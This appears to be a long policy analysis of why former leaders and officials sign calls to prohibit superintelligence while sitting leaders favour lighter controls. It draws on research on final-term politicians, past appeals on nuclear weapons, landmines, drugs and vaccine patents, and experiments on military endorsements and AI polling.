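Economists and political scientists have tested a related idea, that politicians act differently once they no longer need votes. Politicians in their final term no longer fear losing an election, but they still have to run a government, placate allies and defend legislation. Studying them therefore isolates the effect of electoral pressure from the other constraints of office.

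In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. In states with term limits, they compared years when the governor could run for re-election with years when the governor could not. Taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again, which created a budget cycle in those states.

That is good evidence that elections restrain governors, but it does not show that governors who can't run again act on their convictions. Besley and Case interpreted their results using a reputation model, in which politicians who want re-election work harder to impress voters. A governor in a final term may raise taxes because she always thought they should be higher, or because she has stopped working to keep them down.

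A politician who no longer faces voters can act on her conscience, but she can also enrich herself. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used federal audit reports on randomly selected Brazilian municipalities. They found that mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than mayors who could not.

Voting in Congress is closer to signing a statement, since a vote is also a public statement of position. *Severing the Electoral Connection* (Rothenberg and Sanders, 2000) reported that members leaving the House of Representatives changed how they voted more than those who stayed, and also voted less often. *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress* (Carson and colleagues, 2004) reanalysed the question and disputed the finding that departing members had shifted their positions. Lott and Bronars (1993) had earlier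 found no significant change in House members' final-term voting between 1975 and 1990. *Changing Minds? Not in Congress!* (Poole, 2007) found that members keep much the same ideological position throughout their careers.

On balance, departing legislators put in less effort but mostly keep their opinions. One likely reason is that voters choose people who already agree with them, so few legislators have hidden convictions to reveal when they leave. Party leaders may choose ministers in a similar way. The studies are weaker evidence about a new subject such as superintelligence, because a member could reverse their view on one issue without changing their general left–right score.

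The few sitting leaders who cannot run again show no sign of a hidden wish for prohibition either. The US constitution bars Trump from a third term, and he has rejected international control of AI. Emmanuel Macron cannot stand in France's 2027 election, and the Paris Call he hosted contains no ban. Biden had about nine weeks left in office when he reached his narrow nuclear understanding with Xi Jinping. If sitting leaders avoided signing mainly for fear of losing an election, at least one of these presidents might have gone further. None did, so difficulties that last until the final day in office, such as those of enforcement and diplomacy, probably matter more.

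### Retirement and legacy

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied survivors of Hiroshima, used the phrase "retirement syndrome" to describe how officials turned against nuclear weapons when they left the institutions responsible for them. In his account, the work itself makes it hard to think clearly about mass death. People who plan for nuclear war learn to treat it as a technical problem, and their colleagues reinforce the habit every day. After they retire, they no longer need that defence. This differs from gaining the freedom to speak, because officials may not have been fully aware of their opposition while in post.

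General Lee Butler's career partly fits this pattern. He commanded America's strategic nuclear forces from 1991 until he retired in 1994, and within three years he was publicly advocating the abolition of nuclear weapons, including in a 1996 statement by retired generals. By his own account, he moved slowly from firm belief in deterrence to support for abolition. The change began in office, where he examined the American list of nuclear targets himself, found it grossly excessive, and pushed to shorten it. He also supported taking bombers off constant alert. He was therefore able to act on his doubts while in command, but he kept to what a commander could properly recommend.

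Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wrote in the 1983 article *The Military Role of Nuclear Weapons* that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to start a nuclear war under any circumstances. NATO's official strategy at the time kept that option open. If his account is accurate, he already held this view in office and waited until he was free to state it publicly. He had an obvious reason to wait, since announcing it as defence secretary would have undermined the threat on which the alliance relied.

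But both presidents were dead by 1983 and could not confirm the conversations, and McNamara had a reputation to repair after Vietnam. He left the Pentagon for the presidency of the World Bank, which he held until 1981. The following spring, he joined three other former officials in urging NATO to consider renouncing the first use of nuclear weapons. This was 14 years after he left the defence department but less than a year after he left his last major post. The timing fits well with his being free from office, but it fits equally well with his having begun, at 65, to consider how history would judge him.

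The case for the legacy explanation in AI is that signing early could help a former official's reputation and carries little risk to it. Early signatories will be on record as having warned the world if superintelligence ends in disaster or comes close, and hardly anyone will remember that they signed if nothing happens. Signing is also easy, since a former president who already has an international reputation can do it by email. A warning about a threat to humanity also suits what Robinson and Santos, a Nobel peace laureate, are known for. Browne, who worked for years on reducing nuclear risks, explicitly connects that work with superintelligence.

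Signing is riskier than it looks, because if superintelligence cured major diseases and remained under control, the signatories would be on record as having tried to stop it. One would also expect sincere people to sign. Someone who spent decades on nuclear disarmament probably knows more about such risks than most people, and may well recognise a new catastrophic risk sooner.

A larger problem with both Lifton's idea and the legacy explanation is that observers infer the motive from the timing. Retirement lasts much longer than high office, so officials would often change their minds after leaving even if office had no effect on their views. If an official spends four years in a senior post, lives for another 25, and is equally likely to change her mind in any of those 29 years, there is an 86 percent chance (25/29) that the change comes after she leaves. A list of retired officials who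 changed their minds is therefore very weak evidence for either explanation, particularly when nobody has counted those who retired and still believed in deterrence.

A cluster of conversions soon after departure would be stronger evidence. In the same example, the change has only a 7 percent chance (2/29) of falling in the first two years after leaving. Hunt and Jones spoke out within two years, but the debate about prohibiting superintelligence is so new that any recent minister who joined it would have done so soon after leaving. None of the six signatories in the table joined it within two years of leaving.

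Sitting leaders also care about their legacy. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, named his proposed G20 compact after the city. Concern for legacy can explain why a leader wants his name, or his city's, on an AI agreement, but without the constraints of office it cannot explain why former leaders choose a prohibition while sitting leaders choose guardrails.

### Leaving office for an AI company

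Many former officials have used their freedom to join the industry. Sunak is the most striking case because he warned about superintelligence while prime minister. In October 2023, shortly before hosting the first AI safety summit, he said in a speech that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He left office in July 2024. In October 2025, the month Robinson and Mullen signed the Statement on Superintelligence, the official committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs published its advice on his new roles as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. It told him not to lobby the government for them during his first two years out of office, and he said he would give his pay to charity.

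George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its work with governments. Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister in the same government, had become a senior executive at Meta. In the United States, General Paul Nakasone retired as director of the National Security Agency in early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Mullen, who has a similar background, later asked governments to restrain OpenAI and other companies.

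Some people join a company without leaving public service. Matt Clifford was one of two representatives the prime minister appointed for the 2023 summit, according to a UK Parliament committee transcript. He later took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government how it had assessed conflicts of interest before agreeing to let Clifford hold both roles, and what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information.

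Companies pay for contacts in government as well as for advice. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal et al., 2012) studied Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent on average. A former minister who hopes to sell access therefore has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the people now in power, and to avoid demanding a ban they oppose.

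The signatories tend to have new employers after leaving office. Of the nine former leaders and ministers displayed on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, seven list a current position at a university, think tank or nonprofit, and none lists one at an AI company. Maria João Rodrigues, a former Portuguese employment minister, is president of a foundation that also signed the Call. For people in these jobs, signing carries little professional risk and may help their work.

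These jobs could be a cause of the former officials' views or a result of them. People who fear superintelligence are less likely to get an offer from a company like OpenAI, and less likely to accept one. Working for an AI company doesn't rule out signing, however. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, both signed the Global Call. The Statement on Superintelligence would have been harder for them to sign because it directly opposes their employers' plans.

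## What became of earlier prohibition calls by former officials?

Before the AI statements, former officials signed appeals on nuclear weapons, landmines, drugs and vaccine patents, and governments have had between five and thirty years to act on them. Of the six appeals below, only the signatories of the vaccine patent appeal got the announcement they wanted from the leader they addressed, and he was already considering it before they wrote. Most of the others got a refusal or a weaker policy.

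| Appeal | Signatories | Main request | What governments did next | Credit due to the signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, December 1996 | 61 generals and admirals, nearly all retired, from 17 countries | Deep cuts, lower alert, and elimination as the long-term principle | The White House reaffirmed deterrence | Little |
| Nuclear weapons, January 2007 | Three former US cabinet members and a former senator | Adopt the goal of a world without nuclear weapons and start on practical steps | Obama adopted the goal in 2009 and signed New START in 2010; no abolition | Some for the goal, little for the treaty |
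| Nuclear ban treaty, September 2020 | 56 former leaders and ministers from 22 US allies | Join the treaty | None of the 22 is known to have joined | None visible |
| Landmines, April 1996 | 15 retired US commanders | Lead the way to a total international ban | Clinton backed a ban with exceptions; 122 other states signed a treaty in 1997 | Little in Washington, indirect at most abroad |
| Drugs, June 2011 | A 19-member commission that included former presidents | Decriminalise drug use and regulate cannabis | The US and Mexico rejected the report; some places later legalised cannabis | Unclear |
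| Vaccine patents, April 2021 | 175 former leaders and Nobel laureates | Support a waiver of patent and related rules | Biden backed a waiver three weeks later; the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed a narrower one in 2022 | Little |

### Nuclear weapons

On 4 December 1996 two retired American generals, Lee Butler and Andrew Goodpaster, called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. The next day 61 generals and admirals made a similar appeal. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Pro-Nuclear-Weapon-Abolition statements by Retired Generals & Admirals* (1996) gives the full list, which includes 19 Americans and 18 Russians but nobody from China. Like the AI lists, it had no sitting minister but did have a serving legislator, Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee of the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament.

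The officers wanted Washington and Moscow to cut to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each and gradually take the remaining weapons off alert. They wanted long-term policy to be based on the principle of "continuous, complete and irrevocable elimination". But they conceded that the nuclear powers would not accept a timetable, and that nobody could yet describe the conditions for the final step. A government could have agreed to nearly all of this and still kept a nuclear deterrent for decades.

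The White House turned down the call for nuclear abolition the same day. A spokesman, David Johnson, said deterrence would remain "the cornerstone" of American strategy for some time, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition* (1996).

Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's policy chief, gave a fuller answer two months later at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, published as *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997). He pointed out that the United States had accepted nuclear disarmament as a goal in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and that President Clinton had told the UN the previous September that he looked forward to the weapons' ultimate elimination. But Slocombe objected to treating abolition as a near-term goal, because Russia might turn hostile again and other states were seeking weapons of mass destruction.

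In March 1997 Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed at Helsinki to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads each. The Arms Control Association reported that Butler later cited the agreement as progress, but the officers seem to deserve little credit for it. Slocombe had said it was already American policy to make further cuts once the START II arms treaty came into force. The treaty never came into force, and the Helsinki targets lapsed with it.

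William Perry was defence secretary at the time of the officers' appeal and left office the following month. Slocombe credited him with the phrase "lead and hedge", meaning that America would lead in cutting its arsenal but keep enough to deter a hostile Russia. Ten years later Perry, who had helped to run the government that turned down the officers' appeal, co-wrote one himself with George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007), a newspaper article, endorsed abolition as a goal and a list of practical steps towards it. As with most of the AI signatories, too much time passed between his leaving office and signing for the dates to show whether he had changed his mind.

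The four found a more willing audience than the generals had. According to *Toward a Nuclear-Free World* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2008), Margaret Beckett, then Britain's foreign secretary, signalled her government's support in June 2007. *A Joint Enterprise* (Andreasen, 2009) notes that Barack Obama backed their initiative as president-elect. In Prague in April 2009, he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, though he said it might not happen in his lifetime. He met the four in the Oval Office a month later. In April 2010 he signed New START, which limited America and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

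Obama's endorsement is better evidence of influence than the order of events. Four cold warriors from both parties probably made it safer for a president to favour abolition. The case for crediting them with New START is much weaker, because an older treaty, START I, was due to expire in December 2009 and any president would have had to decide what should replace it.

New START's ceiling was close to the range the retired officers had named in 1996. But it limited only deployed warheads, not those in storage, a gap the officers had complained about in earlier treaties. To win the Senate's approval, Obama also promised more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex. By then the four authors had also turned to maintaining the arsenal. Their third article, from January 2010, is titled "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent" in the collection by Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2011). New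 START expired in February 2026, and no nuclear power has given up its weapons since the Prague speech.

The 2020 signatories made a more definite request, asking their successors to join the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. According to the *Open Letter in Support of the 2017 Treaty* (2020), they came from 20 NATO members, Japan and South Korea, all of which claim protection from American nuclear weapons. They included Ban Ki-moon, a former UN secretary-general, and two former heads of NATO, Javier Solana and Willy Claes.

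The treaty was six ratifications short of the 50 it needed when the letter appeared, according to The New York Times' *Former World Leaders Urge Ratification of Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* (2020). It reached 50 within five weeks and came into force the following January. The timing alone does not show that the letter succeeded, because the missing ratifications came from countries such as Jamaica and Honduras, whose governments the signatories were not addressing.

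The US government was lobbying against the treaty. It wrote to countries that had joined, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, and described NATO as united against the treaty, according to CBS News' *U.S. urges nations to withdraw support for U.N. nuclear weapons ban treaty*. None of the 22 allies is known to have joined since. Neither have the ten other countries then in NATO, so having a former minister sign the letter for the treaty made no visible difference.

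Tim Wright of ICAN, the campaign behind the treaty, had hoped for debates in parliaments and "shifts in national positions", according to ICAN's *56 former leaders*. Norway, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands came closest to such a shift when they sent observers to the treaty's first meeting in 2022, but all four had stopped sending them by 2025.

### Landmines

On 3 April 1996, 15 retired American commanders published a full-page letter in The New York Times asking President Clinton to lead efforts towards a total and permanent international ban on antipersonnel mines. The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Chester (1999) counts 14 signatories in *Influence and Outcome*, a US Army officer's master's thesis, but the Congressional Record (1996) and Human Rights Watch's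 *In Its Own Words* (1997) both give 15.

The commanders made a narrow request that left out anti-tank mines and mines that a soldier sets off by command, and they denied that a ban would lead to bans on other weapons. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, a campaigning charity, drafted the letter and paid for the page.

Clinton seemed likely to agree even before the generals' letter. He had proposed the eventual elimination of these mines at the UN in 1994, and in February 1996 he signed a law for a one-year moratorium on using them, to begin in 1999. In March Madeleine Albright, his ambassador to the UN, urged him to get rid of them altogether. By the time of the letter, John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had also ordered a policy review, and an official had quoted him as being "inclined to eliminate" them all.

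On 16 May, in *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative*, Clinton (1996) announced that the United States would seek a worldwide ban "as soon as possible" and destroy more than four million "dumb" mines, which stay live until someone sets them off or clears them. But it would keep dumb mines in Korea and for training, and it could use self-destructing "smart" mines anywhere until an international ban took effect. Chester called this "essentially no change", since smart mines made up most of the American stock. That seems harsh given the decision to destroy four million mines, though the armed forces did keep the ones they most wanted. Jones attended the announcement, but another signatory, Henry Emerson, stayed away in protest.

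Part of Chester's explanation is electoral. Clinton, who had never served in the military, was about to run against Bob Dole, a wounded veteran of the Second World War, and did not want to seem careless with soldiers' lives. Support from retired generals could partly protect him from that charge, but opposition from the serving chiefs could undo that protection. Shalikashvili told The Washington Post that he owed it to the young Americans who might die on some future battlefield without protective mines, and to their parents, to consider those deaths.

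That same spring, public dissent was riskier for a serving official than for the retired commanders. Timothy Connolly, a Pentagon official, criticised the landmine policy in The New York Times in March. A month later the Pentagon told him to pack his belongings and leave by five o'clock. The retired commanders had also criticised the policy in public, but they could not be dismissed because they had already left their posts.

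Other governments eventually produced the landmine ban. The UN talks on mines worked by consensus, so opponents such as India and China could weaken any text, according to the Institute for Policy Studies. In October 1996 Canada invited willing states to negotiate a separate treaty, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, as the Arms Control Association reported in *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

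The Clinton administration still wanted a ban in principle. Albright introduced a UN resolution calling for one in November 1996, with more than six dozen co-sponsors, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US statements on landmines* (1996). But the administration preferred the slow UN Conference on Disarmament to Canada's talks, joined those talks late, and didn't sign the resulting treaty because it wanted to keep its mines in Korea.

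The 15 commanders can claim little credit for this. They asked Clinton to lead, and he didn't. Canada, the Netherlands, Australia and Germany all renounced the mines in the two months or so to mid-April, but these renunciations began before the letter. The commanders may have helped indirectly by making it harder for any government to insist that soldiers needed these weapons. Human Rights Watch quoted them for that purpose in July 1997, while governments were still negotiating the treaty.

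The United States later came close to joining the landmine treaty. In May 1998 Clinton pledged to join by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives. By the end of 2001, 124 members of Congress had written to George W. Bush because they had heard that the Pentagon wanted to abandon the pledge, according to Arms Control Association's *Bush Urged to Redirect Landmine Policy Review* (2002). Bush dropped it in 2004. In 2022 the Biden administration brought American policy into line with the treaty's main requirements everywhere except Korea but did not join, according to Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*.

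The treaty has since lost members. Wikipedia's *Ottawa Treaty* article listed 162 parties in March 2026. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, had decided to leave after it invaded Ukraine.

### A call to end a prohibition

Former leaders challenged the prohibition of drugs while ministers upheld it, so the split over AI can't be explained simply by former leaders liking bans or ministers disliking them. In 2009 a Latin American commission criticised the war on drugs. Three former presidents had convened it, according to WOLA, a research and advocacy group: Mexico's Ernesto Zedillo, Colombia's César Gaviria and Brazil's Fernando Henrique Cardoso. All three then joined the Global Commission on Drug Policy, which Cardoso chaired. In June 2011 it declared the global war on drugs a failure. It recommended decriminalisation, legal regulation of cannabis and treating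 drug use as a health problem, according to TNI's *End the War on Drugs* (2011).

The American and Mexican governments rejected the report at once. Gil Kerlikowske, who ran drug policy at the White House, called it "misguided", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2011), an outlet hostile to both governments. Mexico was rejecting the advice of its own former president, and Washington was rejecting the advice of George Shultz, the commission's honorary chair. The former officials on drugs and on AI wanted opposite things from the law, but both groups wanted a large departure from the existing policy that ministers have to defend.

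George Papandreou was the only sitting head of government named on any of these six appeals. He was prime minister of Greece when the Global Commission on Drug Policy's *War on Drugs* (2011) listed him as a commissioner. Serving on an international panel probably committed his government to less than signing a demand addressed to it would have, but he still lent his name to a proposal that Washington opposed.

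Juan Manuel Santos was also in office then, as president of Colombia. Later in 2011, while still president, he said he could accept legalisation if the rest of the world did. Governments that fear acting alone on superintelligence could make the same kind of conditional offer. After his presidency, Santos joined the drug commission, and he later signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

Voters in Colorado and Washington State legalised cannabis in November 2012, and the parliaments of Uruguay and Canada followed in 2013 and 2018. It is unclear how much the commission contributed, since Californians had legalised medical cannabis in 1996 and the 2012 votes came out of local campaigns. There has been less progress on the commission's broader aims. Oregon decriminalised the possession of small amounts of all drugs in 2021 but made it a crime again in 2024, and the UN drug treaties remain in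 force.

### Vaccine patents

India and South Africa proposed in October 2020 that the WTO suspend intellectual property rules during the pandemic, so that more manufacturers could make vaccines. On 14 April 2021 former leaders and Nobel laureates asked President Biden to support a waiver. More than 60 of them were former heads of state or government, according to Reuters (2021). UNRIC's *COVID-19* (2021) lists Gordon Brown, François Hollande, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and, again, Santos among them. Three weeks later, on 5 May, the Biden administration announced that it supported a waiver for vaccines.

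The timing of this letter suggests influence more strongly than that of any other appeal, but the letter can't have introduced the idea of a waiver to Biden. Its signatories wrote that they were "encouraged by news" that the administration was considering one, according to infojustice's *175 Former Heads of State and Nobel Laureates Call on President Biden* (2021). More than 100 WTO members already supported the idea, and Biden had promised as a candidate to share vaccine technology with other countries. The letter may have strengthened the case of officials who favoured the waiver.

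His announcement at first persuaded most of the opposing countries to change their minds, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), but six months later the WTO had made no progress. The WTO works by consensus, so the remaining opponents could hold out for a weaker text. In June 2022, when the world already had more vaccine doses than it was using, WTO members agreed to let eligible developing countries override patents on Covid vaccines for five years. They left out tests and treatments, and they did not require companies to share manufacturing know-how, which the letter's signatories had called for alongside the waiver.

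### Why the order of events proves little

Campaigners tend to publish letters when a decision is near, because that is when a letter might help. Letters would therefore often appear shortly before decisions even if leaders never read them. In the vaccine case, the likely decision was partly a cause of the letter, since news of it encouraged the people who signed.

A small calculation shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a government has a probability p₀ of adopting a policy without a letter and p₁ with one, and suppose the letter can only help. If the government does adopt the policy, the chance that the letter made the difference is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. For a sympathetic leader who was 60 percent likely to act anyway and becomes 65 percent likely after the letter, that comes to 5/65, or about 8 percent. For a hostile leader who goes from 1 percent to 3 percent, it is 2/3, or 67 percent. (The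 figures are invented.)

So the appeals that governments grant most often probably deserve the least credit when they succeed. Signing an appeal to a sympathetic leader can still be more useful than signing one to a hostile leader, because in this example it raises the chance of success by five percentage points rather than two.

Timing alone does not show that the vaccine letter had an effect, as the landmine letter illustrates. In March 1996 Shalikashvili was reportedly inclined to eliminate all antipersonnel mines, but about two weeks after 15 generals wrote the landmine letter, Pentagon and White House staff were proposing to wait until 2010. The letter is unlikely to have persuaded the Pentagon to keep its mines. More likely, officials faced the practical drawbacks only once a decision was close, which would have happened without the letter.

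Public praise from a leader, such as Obama's for the four authors, is stronger evidence than dates, although politicians also like to cite distinguished supporters of decisions they have already made. Internal papers showing that officials changed a draft because of an appeal would be stronger still.

### The conditions that accompanied success

Governments moved furthest when their leaders were already sympathetic, when the request let them keep most of what they valued, or when they could act without the country most opposed, but none of these conditions was enough by itself.

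Obama and Biden were both sympathetic before they took office. Clinton was also sympathetic on landmines, but he still sided with his serving military advisers over 15 retired ones. A leader who follows retired advisers has to keep working with the serving ones he overruled, and they can say publicly that they warned him.

How much a government would have to give up matters more than how narrowly a request is worded. The 2020 signatories asked for one clearly defined act, joining an existing treaty. That would have meant renouncing the American nuclear protection on which their countries' defence rested, and none of the governments did it. The 2007 call by four former US statesmen was for a world without nuclear weapons, a far larger goal, but a president could adopt it in a speech and keep his arsenal. The US government also had little to give up by supporting the vaccine waiver, since much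 of the cost would have fallen on drug companies.

The largest practical changes came where governments could act without the main holdout. Canada and its partners outlawed landmines without the United States, and Uruguay legalised cannabis while the UN treaties still forbade it. Governments could not do this for vaccines because the WTO requires consensus.

A ban also has to do some good without the countries that refuse to join. Landmines injure people where soldiers lay them, so a country that clears its own fields is safer whatever the United States does. The nuclear ban treaty came into force without any of the nuclear powers and has not removed any warheads. A superintelligence ban without the United States and China would probably have the same weakness.

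These conditions are only a rough guide, because three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations and there are only six appeals to compare. The appeals are also not fully independent, since some people signed more than one. General John Galvin signed both the landmine letter and the 1996 nuclear statement. Shultz and Solana both worked on nuclear weapons and drugs.

### The appeals that people forget

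People remember these six appeals partly because the signatories were famous or because something happened afterwards, which makes such appeals look more successful than they are. If governments granted ten of 100 appeals by former officials, and people remembered 80 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures, they would recall eight successes and 18 failures. The success rate would appear to be 31 percent instead of 10. Measuring the true rate would require a complete list of such appeals over some period, including those that newspapers ignored, and nobody appears to have compiled one.

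Appeals against change are especially easy to forget. In July 1997, 24 retired four-star generals wrote to Clinton to oppose a Senate bill that would have stopped the armed forces from deploying new antipersonnel mines from 2000. They urged him to resist any moratorium on self-destructing mines, as Kozaryn (1997) reported in *Military Leaders Oppose Bill*. They outnumbered the 15 commanders who had asked for a ban the year before. The bill did not become law and the United States kept its self-destructing mines, so the generals got what they wanted sooner than the signatories of any of the six appeals above. They too probably deserve little credit, because the Pentagon already agreed with them.

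## Do former officials' endorsements influence the public or governments on AI?

Former officials' endorsements have probably changed few people's minds about AI, and there is little sign that they influenced governments. In experiments on military endorsements, the largest effect on the public as a whole was seven percentage points, measured among people who had just read about the endorsement. When sitting leaders explained in September 2026 why they wanted tighter control of AI, they cited hacking incidents and warnings from scientists and executives. The signatures have been more useful to campaigners, who cite them to show that support for a ban crosses party lines.

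### Retired officers and public opinion

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a former president or a retired admiral can change people's views on AI policy. The best substitute is American research on military endorsements, much of it by the political scientists James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp. In their experiments, a randomly chosen group read a sentence about what military people thought before answering a question, and a control group answered without reading it. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance must therefore come from the sentence.

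In *Military Campaigns* (2012), Golby, Dropp and Feaver tested endorsements of presidential candidates. In *Listening to the Generals* (2013), they studied support for using force abroad. Golby and Feaver repeated the election experiment in October 2020, this time including retired officers, and described the results on Good Authority, a political science site.

| Experiment | Sample | What respondents read | Effect on the whole sample |
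|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 election | 2,517 registered voters in three groups | Most members of the military and veterans support Obama (or Romney) | None that was statistically significant |
| Use of force, 2012 | 5,500 adults | Senior military leaders oppose (or support) an intervention | Support fell by 7 points (or rose by 3) |
| 2020 election | Five groups of about 850 | Most members of the military, or most retired admirals and generals, support Biden (or Trump) | None that was statistically significant |

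The 2012 election experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 840 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly five points between groups. Obama's support was 45 percent in the control group and 48 percent among people who read that the military backed him. But it was also 48 percent among people who read that the military backed his opponent, so the three-point gap looks like noise.

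Independents seemed to respond more. Obama's support among them was 32 percent without an endorsement and 41 percent with one. However, each group had only about 100 independents, so even a gap of 13 points can arise by chance. The shift also shrank to four points when Golby and colleagues included independents who leaned towards a candidate. A shift of nearly ten points towards Biden among independents in 2020 makes the effect more believable.

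Golby and Feaver's explanation is that military support for a Democrat surprised people. If they are right, the most persuasive signatories of an AI statement would be those nobody expected to sign. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs might persuade more people than a longtime disarmament campaigner, since many would expect a military officer to want the most powerful technology available.

The experiment on the use of force is closer to the AI case because it concerned a policy. Military opposition moved opinion more than twice as far as support did, and Mullen's signature is also a form of opposition. The effect was strongest among Republicans, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), an announcement by CNAS, the think tank that published the study. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), Golby,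 Feaver and Dropp found the same imbalance across nearly 12,000 interviews. Military leaders' views mattered mainly by changing whether people thought a mission was legitimate, and less by changing whether they expected it to succeed.

But those leaders were commenting on war, their profession. A retired admiral has no comparable authority on whether anyone can control superintelligence, so seven points is probably closer to an upper limit than to the likely effect.

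The public does not distinguish sharply between serving and retired officers. In the 2020 experiment, endorsements from the two groups had roughly the same effect, and about 60 percent of Americans said retired officers' views reflected those of active-duty personnel at least somewhat closely. Some readers may therefore take Mullen's signature as the opinion of the armed forces, although he has not spoken for them since 2011.

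Few members of the public would recognise Mullen's name. Good Authority reported that nearly 60 percent of survey respondents had never heard of Jim Mattis and David Petraeus or did not know whether they were retired, although Mattis had recently been defence secretary. More than 80 percent could not recognise other prominent officers, including Mark Milley, who took over Mullen's old job in 2019. Any influence Mullen has on the general public therefore comes from his title.

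People also have to hear about an endorsement before it can affect them. If one adult in ten learned that a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and the news raised support among them by the full seven points, national support for a prohibition would rise by 0.7 points, which an ordinary poll could not detect.

Endorsements can backfire when they look partisan. Democrats who read that the military was behaving in a partisan Republican way rated its competence, ethics and honesty 10 to 16 points lower, and Republicans reacted similarly to reports of Democratic partisanship. Good Authority's *Three things to know about military endorsements for the 2020 campaign* (2020) describes a 2018 experiment by Michael Robinson in which the public lost trust in retired officers who endorsed partisan candidates. Mullen has long shared this concern, and after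 the 2008 election, while still chairman, he became the first high-profile serving officer to call for an end to retired officers' endorsements.

His signature on the Statement is consistent with that position, because he endorsed a policy and did so alongside both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. A list of signers from both parties offers some protection against a backlash, though that would weaken if a ban on superintelligence became one party's cause.

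Retired officers' motives for endorsing are easier to study than their influence. In *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is*, Griffiths and Simon (2021) matched 1,340 endorsements of presidential candidates by 1,041 retired officers between 2004 and 2016 with the officers' campaign donations. They concluded that about 10 officers endorsed for material gain, 193 to advance their political beliefs, and the remaining 80 percent or so out of solidarity with peers or acquaintances. *Let's Use Peer Pressure to End Political Endorsements by Retired Generals* (2020), published in Defense One, states more bluntly that they endorse "because their friends ask them".

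That third group is everyone who didn't fit the other two, so it may include officers with strong convictions who don't give money to politicians. Still, the finding fits what is known about how campaigners recruited Robinson and others through existing contacts. A voter who knew that most endorsers were doing a friend a favour would have good reason to discount the endorsement.

### Polls on a prohibition

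The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement measured existing support, so it cannot show that the signatures persuaded anyone. It found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, according to Hardin. The institute published the results and the prominent names on the same day, so respondents answered before they could have seen the list. To measure the effect of the signatures, a pollster would have to show the names to a random half of the sample, or at least ask the same question again later.

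Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the poll's result. He announced that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting the 5 percent from 100. That remainder includes everyone who was undecided or wanted some other policy. The 64 percent is the better measure of support for the Statement.

Even that figure depends on what else people can choose. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Most questions asked voters to choose between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, including a ban, and the institute found negligible differences between the parties.

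The two polls are compatible, because a person can agree that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and still prefer required safeguards to a ban. Together they put the American public between the two groups of officials. Voters want standards that companies must meet, which is more than sitting governments asked for in the Call for Control, but many would stop short of the prohibition that Mullen and Robinson signed. Both pollsters favour regulation, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

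Recent surveys come close to testing the effect of endorsements on AI policy, but don't quite do so. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But each man made a different argument, so voters may have been responding to the argument rather than the speaker. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, varied the features of a proposed regulation but not who backed it. In an experiment on messages about AI's environmental impact, it made little difference whether the messages came from a scientist or a journalist.

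Campaigners acted as if famous signatures had not won over the public. In April 2026, six months after the Statement appeared, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was still a "massive awareness gap". His group and others had begun paying more attention to online video creators. Wealthy donors had spent the previous decade funding efforts to persuade elite institutions. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, found that the public still ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI.

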